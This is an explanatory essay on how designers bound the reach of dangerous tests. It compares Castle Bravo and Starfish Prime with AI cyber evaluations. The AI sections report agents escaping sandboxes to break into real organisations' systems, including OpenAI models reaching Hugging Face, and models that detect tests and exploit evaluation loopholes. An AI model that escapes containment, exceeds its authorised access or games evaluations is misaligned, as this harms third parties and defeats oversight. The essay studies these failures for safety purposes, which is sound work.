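# How reliably developers can bound the reach of dangerous capability tests

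## What it means to bound the effects of a dangerous test

A dangerous test is an experiment whose effects could seriously harm people, land or computer systems outside it. Governments have exploded nuclear weapons and released live bacteria on islands to see what they would do, and AI developers now have their newest models try to break into computer networks. Before such a test, its designers state how far the effects can reach, and they keep people and systems outside that limit. They run the test because they do not know its result. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that safety testing of a model comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". The safety of everyone outside the limit therefore depends on a prediction made before the result is known.

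The effects of a test are harder to bound when the unknown quantity it measures also determines how far those effects can reach. The yield of a new bomb is such a quantity, and so is a new AI model's skill at breaking into computers. Many tests don't have this problem. A carmaker that crashes a new car into a concrete block doesn't know how the doors will buckle, but the answer makes little difference to how far the wreckage can fly.

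### Source, pathway and barrier

The hazard zone of a test is the area, people or computer systems that its effects can reach. Its size depends on the source, meaning what the test releases and how much of it, such as explosive yield, live organisms or the actions of a capable AI agent. It also depends on the pathways by which effects can travel to people or things outside the test, and on the barriers that designers count on to block them, such as distance, rock, water, a treatment that kills bacteria or network controls.

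Environmental regulators reason in the same way. *LCRM*, the British government's guidance on contaminated land, tells assessors to trace each contaminant along a pathway to a "receptor", which may be a person, a crop or a body of water. "Without a linkage, there is not a risk", even where the ground is full of solvent. Designers of dangerous tests rely heavily on this logic because they cannot remove the source, which is what they want to study. They have to cut the pathways, including any that do not exist yet. The British guidance warns that heavier rainfall can open new pathways and that a change of land use can introduce a new receptor.

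Suppose a gardener burns a heap of hedge clippings fifteen metres from a neighbour's wooden shed, inside a ring of bare earth, and promises the neighbour that nothing more than ten metres away will burn. The source is the heat and sparks from the heap. The bare earth should stop fire from spreading through the grass, and the distance should keep airborne sparks from reaching the shed. The promise fails if someone has left a can of petrol in the heap, making the source larger than the gardener thought. It can also fail if the wind rises and carries embers to the shed, along a pathway the gardener believed too short to matter, or if dry leaves blow onto the bare earth and give the fire fuel to cross the barrier.

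One such mistake is enough to let the fire escape, even if every other judgement was sound. A generous margin helps. With a much wider ring and a more distant shed, the fire might stay contained even with the petrol. But a barrier only blocks the pathway it stands across, so widening the ring of bare earth does not stop embers carried through the air.

### Estimates, bounds and model error

The gardener may know from experience that sparks usually land within three metres. That is a best estimate of where the effects will end. The promise about ten metres is a bound, a stated limit that the effects are expected not to pass. Confusing the two is dangerous because if the edge of a danger area is drawn at a fair best estimate, the effects will pass it about half the time.

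Designers turn an estimate into a bound by adding a margin for what they do not know. They usually start with the inputs, such as the strength of the wind, the dryness of the clippings and the size of the heap. They put the worst plausible values into the calculation and set the limit at the result. This deals well with uncertain inputs as long as the calculation itself describes what will happen.

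A prediction can fail because the theory behind it is wrong or incomplete, however good the inputs are. This is model error. Suppose the garden lies on peat. Fire can smoulder through peat underground and surface hours later on the far side of the ring. A calculation about sparks doesn't account for this, and the gardener wouldn't fix the omission by doubling the assumed wind speed.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to a calculated risk. An expert who reports a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster has really reported the chance of disaster given that the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. The chance that matters is then

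P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

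Those inputs are illustrative. Ord and colleagues based the rate of flawed arguments on retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical model estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retraction is a rough proxy for error in a safety case. The chance of disaster if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, as they acknowledge. The correction also matters only where the calculated risk is very small, since a reported risk of 10% barely changes. It matters most where designers claim that something cannot happen at all, as in "the fallout cannot reach the island" or "the agent has no internet access". They are then setting P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, to zero, so all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the claim is mistaken.

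Ord and colleagues found the usual division between uncertain inputs and uncertain models too crude, so they sorted errors into those of theory, of the model built on it, and of calculation. Model error, as defined above, covers the first two but not mistakes in calculation. Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test whose fallout went far beyond the danger area. They conclude that conservative inputs are not enough. A second argument helps if it does not share the assumptions of the first, because both then have to fail before anyone is hurt. A second barrier can also help, provided it does not depend on the same theory.

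### Testing the most an AI model can do

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards goals, carry out tasks with many uncertain steps, and interact with its surroundings, for instance by creating files, acting on the web or handing work to other agents.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a weapon. Developers mainly run these tests on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the method. Evaluators set a threshold of ability above which severe harm becomes possible, then measure the model on substitute tasks that should show how close it is to that threshold. For example,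 they cannot directly test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI help, so they can instead give the model a multiple-choice test on laboratory methods or run a human uplift trial, which measures how well people do a difficult task with the model's help.

Cyber evaluations more closely resemble real attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, by any method it can find. Each attempt by one agent at one task is called a run, and an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs.

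The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out whatever actions the model chooses. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools the agent can use, on its access to the machine that hosts it, and on its contact with the network. Developers have to choose these limits even though, as AISI notes, it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need, how proficient it will be and whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it.

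Evaluators deliberately make the model under test more dangerous. They often turn off the safeguards a released model would have, the filters and monitoring that catch or block dangerous use, because the test should show the most a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for the highest settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It also calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a refusal to hack doesn't show whether the model is able to. Anthropic describes running without cyber safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, though a model may still keep its built-in safety training. Switching off the safeguards removes a barrier just when the model is most capable of harm, and Anthropic accepts that the practice "is safe only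 if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

To decide how strong a barrier must be, developers need to know the most a model could do, and evaluations are poorly suited to showing this. An agent that breaks into a mock system clearly has the ability to do so, but the evaluator learns much less from a failure, because better tools or instructions might have let the agent succeed. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that evaluations can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. They cite a published benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several.

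Few people in the field dispute that tests can miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI treats its own results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a formal treatment of the limits of evaluation, calls the point commonplace. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

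The upper limit of a model's abilities matters most for containment, but evaluations do not establish it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an evaluator worried about misuse needs to know only what human attackers could draw out of a model, whereas a model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator found. An agent in a sandbox might do the same. A sandbox with no connection to any other system would contain agents with a wide range of hacking skill, because the bound would depend on the barrier and hardly at all on an estimate of the agent's skill. But this isolation makes the test less realistic, since a human attacker would have internet access, and evaluators have often been unwilling to accept that loss.

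### What an AI evaluation can reach

A cyber evaluation can endanger other people's computers and the people who use them, however far away they are. A server on another continent may be as easy to reach as one in the next room, and an agent can reach a person as soon as it can send a message. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

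A biological evaluation reaches the outside world by different routes than a cyber evaluation. OpenAI tests whether a model can give useful information to someone making a weapon, including help with laboratory problems, and whether it can work directly with relevant tools such as online ordering. The source is mostly text, and the hazard zone is anyone who might obtain and use it. If evaluators also study whether the model's help improves people's laboratory work, the hazard zone includes the laboratory and anyone exposed to what leaves it. A multiple-choice test releases very little by comparison. The cyber agent, by contrast, carries out the dangerous act itself, and its test differs from a real attack only in the target.

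### Why nuclear and biological tests are worth comparing

People who test bombs, bacteria and software agents all have to set a limit on a test's effects before they know how strong the source is. Nuclear and biological programmes have been doing this for far longer than AI developers. Investigators discovered some of those programmes' errors only years later, when they could read records and sample contaminated ground. The public record of AI evaluations that reached outsiders dates largely from 2026.

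The older programmes are also relevant to staging, which means running tests in order of increasing danger and deciding after each one whether to continue. A small test can expose a wrong theory while the consequences are still small. AI developers have begun to do something similar. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, would wait while smaller training runs and evaluations tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Staging works only to the extent that the small test resembles the large one. If a new effect appears only at full scale, a series of uneventful small tests will make the designers more confident without making the full-scale test any safer.

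Most of the cases compared below involve a failure, largely because failures lead to inquiries and published reports, while a test that stays within its bound may leave only a log entry. The cases can therefore be used to study how bounds fail, but not to estimate how often they do.

The few counts that exist for AI differ enormously. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six, about one in 23,500, that led to unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, about one in 12. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and its count includes failed attempts, so neither figure is a general failure rate. Anthropic's count came from a look-back, which is a search of old records for earlier, unnoticed failures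 after one failure is found. Of the three organisations affected, the two that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, so some tests that appear to have stayed within their bounds probably have records that nobody has yet searched.

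## Castle Bravo, 1954: fallout beyond the danger area

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on the reef of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. The test, called Bravo, was the first in the Castle series and remains the country's most powerful nuclear explosion. Within hours radioactive dust was falling on people more than a hundred miles away, on islands that forecasters had expected to stay clear of harmful fallout.

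In *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) traced the failure through the records of the task force that ran the test. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and Ristvet worked at the agency. They defend the task force against most of its critics, and some of their judgements need checking against their own figures.

### Precautions taken and dropped

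Fallout is radioactive debris that drops out of a nuclear cloud. When the US Navy held the first Bikini tests in 1946, using two bombs several hundred times weaker than Bravo, nobody knew how far fallout would travel over the ocean. The Navy moved the people of Rongelap, Eniwetok and Wotho off their atolls until the tests were over. In 1948 an 18-kiloton test at Eniwetok, with little more than a thousandth of Bravo's yield, left traces of radioactivity 423 miles away at Kwajalein, where a squall had washed them out of the air. The quantities were small, but fallout could evidently travel that far.

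Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton hydrogen explosion, followed at Eniwetok in November 1952. Before the test, the task force evacuated its own people from the atoll and moved the population of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. Afterwards, survey teams could account for only about 5% of the debris. Many planners concluded that the rest had risen into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air that begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics, and would stay there until it had thinned out and lost most of its radioactivity.

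A simpler explanation, given by Wellerstein (2013) in *Castle Bravo revisited*, is that Mike's fallout blew out over open sea, while the monitoring seems to have taken place only on islands. At a meeting on worldwide fallout in December 1953, less than three months before Bravo, scientists similarly concluded that nobody had taken a measurement that would have detected Mike's debris if it had come down.

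The planners of Castle nevertheless took the missing debris as reassurance. In one paper, they wrote that the hazards imagined for Mike appeared unrealistic and, with military budgets shrinking, asked for every effort to avoid evacuating the islanders. Merril Eisenbud directed the Health and Safety Laboratory of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons development. Pierce (2024), in *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*, quotes him recalling that influential people insisted Mike had produced no fallout at all, and that the military therefore refused to provide a means of evacuation. Kunkle and Ristvet blame the refusal on the Navy's Pacific command. They found that the task force had warned the command of a "remote possibility" of fallout on inhabited atolls and had a fallback plan to evacuate people with its own patrol destroyers.

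So the people of Rongelap, whom the Navy had moved for two ordinary atomic bombs in 1946, stayed at home for a hydrogen bomb.

### Six megatons expected, fifteen delivered

The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the exact reason for the error is still secret. The usual explanation is that the designers thought lithium-7, an isotope in the fuel, would be nearly inert, but it added greatly to the explosion. Wellerstein, replying to a reader who quoted this account, doubted that they had simply ignored the isotope, and his understanding was that they had been unsure how it would behave. Before the first atomic test, Los Alamos physicists had been right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but this time they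 had much less margin for a mistake about a nuclear reaction.

Six megatons was the best estimate of the yield, not an upper bound. The task force's scientific leaders had pressed Los Alamos for the largest yield the device could produce, and they received a figure by telegram eleven days before the test. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the designers and the task force's scientists thought 15 megatons possible, which contradicts Wellerstein's description of 6 megatons as the maximum prediction. The task force sensibly used the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment and the maximum yield to plan how to protect people.

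William Ogle, who led the scientific group, set the distances for aircraft using his own higher upper limit of more than 15 megatons, and that decision may have saved their crews. The planners' bound on the immediate effects of the explosion therefore allowed for most of the unexpected yield.

### The danger area and the fallout forecast

The official danger area was a rectangle about 335 miles from east to west and 150 miles from north to south. Its main purpose was to keep foreign ships and aircraft too far away to work out the bombs' yields, not to protect health. The task force's patrols had authority to sink or shoot down intruders.

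Fallout had little to do with where the Navy drew the eastern edge of the danger area. Its first proposed line would have cut the people of Rongelap off from neighbouring Ailinginae, where they fished and gathered breadfruit. After deciding that the islanders posed no threat to security, the Navy moved the line to just west of Ailinginae. This kept Ailinginae open to them, but it left people living close to the edge of a zone that many outsiders later took for the limit of the hazard.

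For each test, the forecasters mapped a new exclusion area specifically for fallout. The sector at risk could not include any inhabited island. To draw the area, they calculated where the winds would carry particles from the cloud. A typical particle fell at about 5,000 feet an hour, so it spent an hour in each 5,000-foot layer of air and drifted with the wind there. They added up these drifts to predict where it would land.

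For Bravo they took the source to be a column of debris 15 miles across, reaching from the reef to the bottom of the stratosphere. They knew they had little data on large surface explosions, so they added margins:

- They counted fallout for 12 hours after the explosion, although experience suggested that 6 would do.
- They included particles down to 70 thousandths of a millimetre, where earlier studies had stopped at 100. This change alone doubled the exclusion area.
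- They widened the area by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10, to allow for the cloud spreading as it travelled.

The forecasters chose generous inputs, but none of these margins covered debris above the column. They did not consider it proven that the stratosphere would trap this debris, and their reason for leaving it out did not depend on that theory. A particle starting at 60,000 feet and falling at 5,000 feet an hour takes 12 hours to reach the sea, and they expected anything that arrived later to be too thinly spread and too weakly radioactive to matter. Their calculation therefore omitted the head of the mushroom cloud, which held most of the debris.

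### The last night

At the midnight briefing before the test, the forecasters expected light and variable winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet. They could not settle on a direction, so they assumed the worst plausible case, a 10-knot wind blowing towards Rongelap and Rongerik. On that assumption, debris would take about two hours to fall through that layer and drift some 20 miles, and the trade winds below would then carry it back towards Bikini. The officers specifically discussed Rongelap, which was more than 100 miles away, and concluded that no fallout should reach it.

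They were less confident about the waters near Bikini and moved the smaller, slower ships from 30 miles out to 50. The staff held a final safety meeting at 4:30 a.m., and the task force fired the bomb at 6:45.

Kunkle and Ristvet reject as "insulting nonsense" some critics' claim that the commanders knew the wind was blowing towards the islands and fired anyway, and the briefing record supports them. The forecasters had considered the unfavourable wind and had a calculation, sound within its limits, that showed it to be harmless. The schedule deserves more criticism. The bomb was ready by 27 February, and the winds on that day and the next were somewhat better, but the task force's orders forbade the first shot before 1 March. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, complained afterwards that he would rather have a test ready early and fire it when the weather was suitable.

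### Two days of fallout

Billiet Edmond, the schoolteacher at Rongelap, let his pupils out at 11:30 and saw a powder settling on the ground. It whitened people's hair and stuck to their skin. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative and told people not to drink from them.

On Rongerik, 28 American servicemen ran a weather station with an automatic radiation monitor that none of them knew how to interpret. Early in the afternoon its pen ran off the top of the scale. The news reached the command ship at about four o'clock, just after an aircraft searching for fallout had reported clean air. The staff on the ship inferred the aircraft's position from its flight plan and the time, and wrongly concluded that it had been near Rongerik. Its crew had stayed too long in a holding pattern and then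 changed route. The officers believed the aircraft's report, suspected that the monitor was broken, and waited.

A second aircraft found contamination near Rongerik that evening. By nine o'clock, in Kunkle and Ristvet's judgement, the commanders knew enough to conclude that they would have to evacuate Rongerik and, by inference, Rongelap. They requested two survey flights to make sure, but both requests sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. Captain Louis Chrestensen, a trained radiation monitor, flew to Rongerik the next morning, measured dangerous levels and began the evacuation without waiting for orders.

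The order to evacuate Rongelap came that afternoon. The destroyers were several hours away and the task force needed the agreement of the territory's civil government, so the islanders did not leave until the morning of 3 March, about two days after the powder began to fall. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the task force had evacuated them "immediately", which the National Security Archive rightly calls misleading.

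The delay in evacuating mattered because fallout gives off most of its radiation early. The Rongelap group received about 130 roentgens of radiation. According to the commission's survey, someone who never left would eventually have received about 180 from Bravo. The two figures come from different measurements, but they suggest that the evacuation spared the islanders less than a third of the dose.

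Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed island residents at about 665. The groups they describe add up to that figure:

| Place | People | Evacuated | Estimated dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 3 March | 130 |
| Ailinginae (a Rongelap fishing party) | 18 | 3 March | 80 |
| Rongerik (US servicemen) | 28 | 2 March | 78 |
| Utirik | 154 | 4 March | 17 |
| Ailuk | 401 | never | 13 |

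The task force's limit for its own personnel was 3.9 roentgens. Many of the Rongelap people developed skin burns, lost hair and had low blood counts, and decades later they had an elevated rate of thyroid nodules large enough to feel. The largest group, on Ailuk, was never evacuated. It is counted as 401 people, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from a 1951 population report. Officers expected a lifetime dose there of somewhat under 20 roentgens and judged that it would cause no medical problems, since the crews of cloud-sampling aircraft were allowed to receive more. But those crews were informed volunteers who did not eat food or drink water with fallout in it. Two destroyers were available, and Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that an evacuation on 4 March would have cut the dose by two-thirds.

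A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, was fishing about 85 miles east of the bomb with 23 men aboard. It was outside the danger area, by 14 miles according to the National Security Archive and by about 25 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. The task force had searched the sector at risk by radar but had not found the vessel. The crew sailed home with fallout on the deck and the catch, and reached port on 14 March. Within days, news of their illness made the accident known around the world. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors blamed infection from his treatment, which had included dozens of transfusions, while the National Security Archive attributes his death to liver disease that radiation may have aggravated.

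### Which error mattered most

The best-known mistake was in the yield, which was 15 megatons, 2.5 times the best estimate of 6. The distance at which an explosion causes a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of its yield, so blast distances were about 36% greater than the estimate implied. Damage expected out to 10 miles would have reached 13.6 miles. No plausible error in the yield estimate could have brought blast damage to Rongelap.

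Cloud width does not follow the blast rule exactly, but applying the rule to the forecasters' column gives a rough estimate. The column widens from 15 miles to about 20, which moves its edge outward by less than 3 miles. Rongelap Island lay about 40 miles outside the exclusion area, so nearly all of that gap is left to be explained by errors about fallout.

The forecasters' main error concerned the source of the fallout. Bravo's cloud rose past 115,000 feet. Ten minutes after the explosion its head was 75 miles across and still growing, and the task force's leaders later described the source as about 100 miles wide, which put its edge more than 40 miles further out than the forecasters had assumed. The cloud also held coarse fragments of reef. Particles at Rongelap measured up to half a millimetre and arrived within five hours, whereas the forecasters had allowed 12 for anything that fell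 from the stratosphere. They had added finer particles to the calculation to guard against debris that drifts a long way, but the danger came from coarse debris that started much higher up than the calculation allowed.

It is not certain that the debris came from the head of the cloud. After the test, three organisations reconstructed the fallout from different assumptions. The Air Force's research command put 80% of the radioactivity in the stem, while the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory put about 90% in the head. All three reconstructions fitted the readings from the islands reasonably well, because nobody had measured the fallout over most of the ocean between them.

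Later tests settled the matter. After Yankee, another Castle bomb, exploded in May, oceanographers sampled the sea and found a broad fallout pattern like the one the naval laboratory had drawn for Bravo. In 1956, aircraft flying through the clouds of large surface explosions measured dose rates five to ten times higher in the head than in the stem. The National Security Archive also accepts Kunkle and Ristvet's explanation, though its commentary is far more critical of the government.

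#### Scaling up from Nevada

Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who specialised in fallout, claimed that his colleagues could have foreseen the disaster by scaling up Jangle, a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada in 1951. Scientists at the naval laboratory had done this months before Bravo, and they did it again afterwards with the true yield. That yield, 15,000 kilotons, was about 13,600 times Jangle's, which multiplies distances by about 24 under the cube-root rule. For 6,000 kilotons, the distance factor would be about 18. Both of the laboratory's maps showed the inhabited atolls far from any hazardous fallout.

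This is the clearest evidence that getting the yield wrong was not the decisive mistake. A forecaster who had put the right yield into this model would still have called Rongelap safe. The cloud from a one-kiloton explosion like Jangle's does not reach the stratosphere, and dry Nevada soil breaks up differently from wet coral, so the planners could learn nothing from Jangle about the part of the cloud that did the harm. They had little confidence in the scaled map for some of these reasons, but they had nothing much better, because they had failed to measure where the debris went from Mike, which was the right size.

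#### How much the yield added

Kunkle and Ristvet go further and argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, since the height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on yield. They point to Union, a 7-megaton Castle test whose cloud they describe as not greatly different from Bravo's. But by their own figures, yield may have mattered more than that. After ten minutes Union's cloud was 45 miles across and Bravo's was 75. If a 6-megaton Bravo had spread in the same proportion, to about 60 miles across instead of 100, its edge would have been some 20 miles further from Rongelap. The naval laboratory's reconstruction already placed the inhabited islands at the extreme edge of the fallout pattern.

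The comparison is rough because Union exploded on a barge over deep water, but it suggests that without the extra yield, the fallout might have caused light contamination rather than injury. Fallout from the expected yield would probably still have reached Rongelap, though how much is uncertain.

Other Castle tests show that yield is a poor guide to the dose in one place. Rongelap received 180 roentgens from Bravo but only 1.7 from Yankee, a 13.5-megaton test. It received 6 roentgens from Koon, which had less than 1% of Yankee's yield. Koon exploded on land and Yankee on a barge, which would help explain why Koon's dose was higher, but the winds also differed.

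Bravo produced far more local fallout than an air burst would have, because the task force set it off on an artificial islet on the reef. The scientists needed solid ground for the long pipes and bunkers they used in their measurements. The planners had considered dropping some of the Castle bombs from aircraft but rejected the idea, partly because they would have lost data and partly because the loaded aircraft would have had to take off near Honolulu. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) wrongly describes the bomb as air-dropped, which hides this important choice.

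#### The wind

Strauss told the press on 31 March 1954 that the wind had failed to follow the predictions, but the mistake was about the cloud. The task force's weather officers objected to his account at once, and its leaders reported an error of about 10 degrees in the important upper winds. The error was in the wrong direction but within the normal range. Over the 125 miles to Rongelap, 10 degrees amounts to about 22 miles, roughly half the distance by which the island lay outside the exclusion area. That is enough to matter, and an error in the other direction might have spared the island the worst of the fallout. But forecasters expect errors of this size, and a bound that fails when one occurs is too tight.

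The error in modeling the source therefore mattered most. The task force's rules already required planners to protect people against the maximum yield. With that yield and a realistic cloud, the map would have shown Rongelap and Rongerik inside the exclusion area. When Kunkle and Ristvet widened the original map to match the real cloud, both atolls fell within it. A second, independent safeguard would also have helped, but the planners had decided against moving the islanders or keeping ships ready nearby.

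### What changed in later tests

After the Lucky Dragon came home, the Navy's Pacific command enlarged the danger area tenfold, to 570,000 square miles. Most of the remaining Castle bombs exploded on barges in the lagoons, as planned before Bravo, partly to keep coral out of the clouds. Sampling the open sea was probably the most useful change, because it closed the measurement gap that had allowed planners to misread Mike.

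Willard Libby, a scientist who became a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that detonating bombs on barges would spread more radioactive material around the world, without coral debris to bring it down quickly near the test site. In 1956 he had sand loaded onto the barges, which made no noticeable difference. For a later test, Oak, the planners deliberately increased the local hazard to reduce the global one. They chose a site on a reef rather than one in deeper water to put more solid particles into the cloud.

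Air drops had a drawback too. In the 1956 Cherokee test, the first American air drop of a megaton-class bomb missed its target by about four miles, and the scientists lost nearly all their measurements of how the device had worked.

Better knowledge of fallout did not prevent mistakes about yield. In December 1957 engineers in Nevada carried out Coulomb-C, a safety test to check that a weapon would not produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. They expected no significant yield and got about 500 tons. Bravo exceeded its best estimate by a factor of 2.5, so a planner could have covered the error by tripling the estimate, but a multiplier does not help when the estimate is close to zero. The planner of a safety test has to set the limit another way, for instance by asking what the device could do if the safety feature under test failed completely.

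## Starfish Prime, 1962: damage of a kind the planners discounted

On the night of 8 July 1962 (9 July in Greenwich), a rocket from Johnston Island carried a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres (250 miles) above the central Pacific, where it exploded with a yield of 1.4 megatons. The test, Starfish Prime, had less than a tenth of Castle Bravo's yield, and unlike Bravo's, its yield was as expected. But the explosion put out street lights some 900 miles away in Hawaii, and over the following weeks, electrons from the bomb disabled satellites that had been far from the explosion.

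Hoerlin (1976), in *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences*, gives a full account of the test and its effects. He was deputy commander of the Los Alamos task unit, according to *A "Quick Look" at the Technical Results of Starfish Prime* (Narin and Dumas, 1962), so he was not a neutral judge. He thought the effects on ordinary life were slight and the scientific returns large, which makes his admission that the planners did not expect the damage to satellites somewhat more credible.

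### What the safety area covered

The task force kept a safety area with a 520-mile radius around Johnston Island, partly because rockets could fall. According to *Astronautical and Aeronautical Events of 1962*, a NASA chronology, a safety officer destroyed a rocket and its warhead on 4 June because the tracking system was malfunctioning, and the wreckage fell into the sea well inside the safety area. The first attempt at Starfish, on 20 June, also failed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific* reports that the rocket began to break apart and that radioactive debris fell on the island.

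The circle was probably so wide because of the risk of eye injury. A bomb that explodes tens of kilometres up can deliver its light before a person can blink, and thin air absorbs little of it. In 1958, before a 3.8-megaton test called Teak, Los Alamos calculated that the flash could burn people's retinas up to 540 miles away on an exceptionally clear day. About 11,000 Marshall Islanders lived within 400 nautical miles of Bikini, the planned site, and they often fished at night. The task force therefore moved Teak and a companion test, Orange, to Johnston Island, which had almost no inhabitants.

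Starfish Prime exploded so high that most of its X-rays travelled hundreds of kilometres before the air absorbed them, and they made the air glow without heating it much. Los Alamos reviewed the danger to spectators in Hawaii and correctly concluded that there was none. Honolulu radio stations relayed the countdown, people watched from beaches and mountaintops, and nobody reported an eye injury. The test produced no significant local fallout, and the disruption to radio, which it was partly meant to study, was milder than forecast.

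### How a bomb's electrons stay in space

The debris from a nuclear bomb contains radioactive fragments of split atoms, which emit fast electrons. Air stops these electrons within a short distance near the ground, but far above the ground the Earth's magnetic field traps them.

An electron trapped in the Earth's magnetic field spirals around a field line, which arches high over the equator and comes down towards the Earth in each hemisphere. The field gets stronger as the line descends and eventually turns the electron back, so the electron bounces between north and south. It also drifts slowly eastward around the planet. Electrons released in one place therefore spread into a shell that encloses the Earth. They stay there until collisions with the thin upper air or disturbances in the magnetic field knock them out.

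The natural radiation belts consist of particles trapped in this way. James Van Allen, a physicist at the State University of Iowa, discovered them in 1958. A satellite that passes through a belt on every orbit accumulates damage to its solar cells and electronics, no matter where it was when the electrons arrived.

### What the 1958 tests had shown

The United States had already made artificial belts on purpose. In October 1957, before Van Allen's discovery, the physicist Nicholas Christofilos proposed using a nuclear explosion to inject electrons into the Earth's magnetic field. The Argus tests of 1958 tested his idea with three bombs of one to two kilotons, exploded about 200 to 540 kilometres above the South Atlantic. Each produced a shell of trapped electrons 90 to 150 kilometres thick. The shells lasted several weeks, and Hoerlin knew of no complaints about them.

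Teak and Orange, a few weeks earlier, had megaton-range yields, but they exploded at 77 and 43 kilometres, where the air was still dense enough to hold back most of the debris. Teak's radiation belt lasted only several days. Hoerlin's figures imply that the Earth's magnetic field trapped about one in ten million of the electrons the debris gave off.

By 1962 the Americans had tested small bombs high up and large bombs lower down, but nobody had yet exploded a large bomb high up. Both kinds of test had left modest radiation belts that soon faded.

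### The dispute in May 1962

Newspapers reported the plan in early May. It included a megaton-range explosion about 200 miles up and a somewhat smaller one at about 500 miles, though the second never took place. The Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1962) collected the reactions. Martin Ryle, a radio astronomer at Cambridge, feared that the natural belt "may never be quite the same again in my lifetime". Bernard Lovell, director of the Jodrell Bank observatory, said the disruption could last up to a decade. He said that if the Americans had data showing that the effects would be temporary, they should publish them before striking a "sledge-hammer blow". Fred Hoyle, another Cambridge astronomer, wanted international consultation but expected the belt to recover quickly. Van Allen called the plan a "magnificent experiment".

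The most accurate official statement before the test came from the British government. In a parliamentary reply given on his behalf on 7 May, the Minister for Science said he did not feel that his evidence entitled him "to predict the extent or duration of any effects" (Hansard, 1962).

Two days later Kennedy told reporters, "Van Allen says it's not going to affect the belt, and it's his!" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). He also said scientists were reviewing the question. On 22 May an American disarmament group published eleven scientists' request to postpone the explosion until an international committee on harmful space experiments could examine it.

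The Atomic Energy Commission released the official reviewers' findings on 28 May. As the Federation of American Scientists summarised them in June, the reviewers expected the higher of the two explosions to push the magnetic field aside for 30 to 40 minutes and remove a few percent of the belt's particles. The belt would return to its original condition "within a few days or weeks". Calculations and the Argus results indicated that the intensity of electrons from the bomb "should not be large" and that the electrons would stay within a thin shell. Most would be lost to the atmosphere "in hours or days", though a small fraction might persist for longer.

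Time magazine later similarly reported that American scientists had expected any radiation added by Starfish itself to "dissipate in a few days". It named Van Allen among them, while another Time report credited him with predicting a belt of dangerous radiation. He may have expected a strong belt that would fade fast, but the two reports leave his position unclear.

Ryle and Lovell predicted how long the effects would last more accurately than the reviewers did. But they worried about losing a natural belt that scientists had barely begun to study, and their published warnings did not predict that a new belt would destroy satellites. A Soviet statement of 3 June came closer to predicting this damage with its warning of danger to future cosmonauts, but it also included the claim that the test could "change the weather".

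### Street lights and satellites

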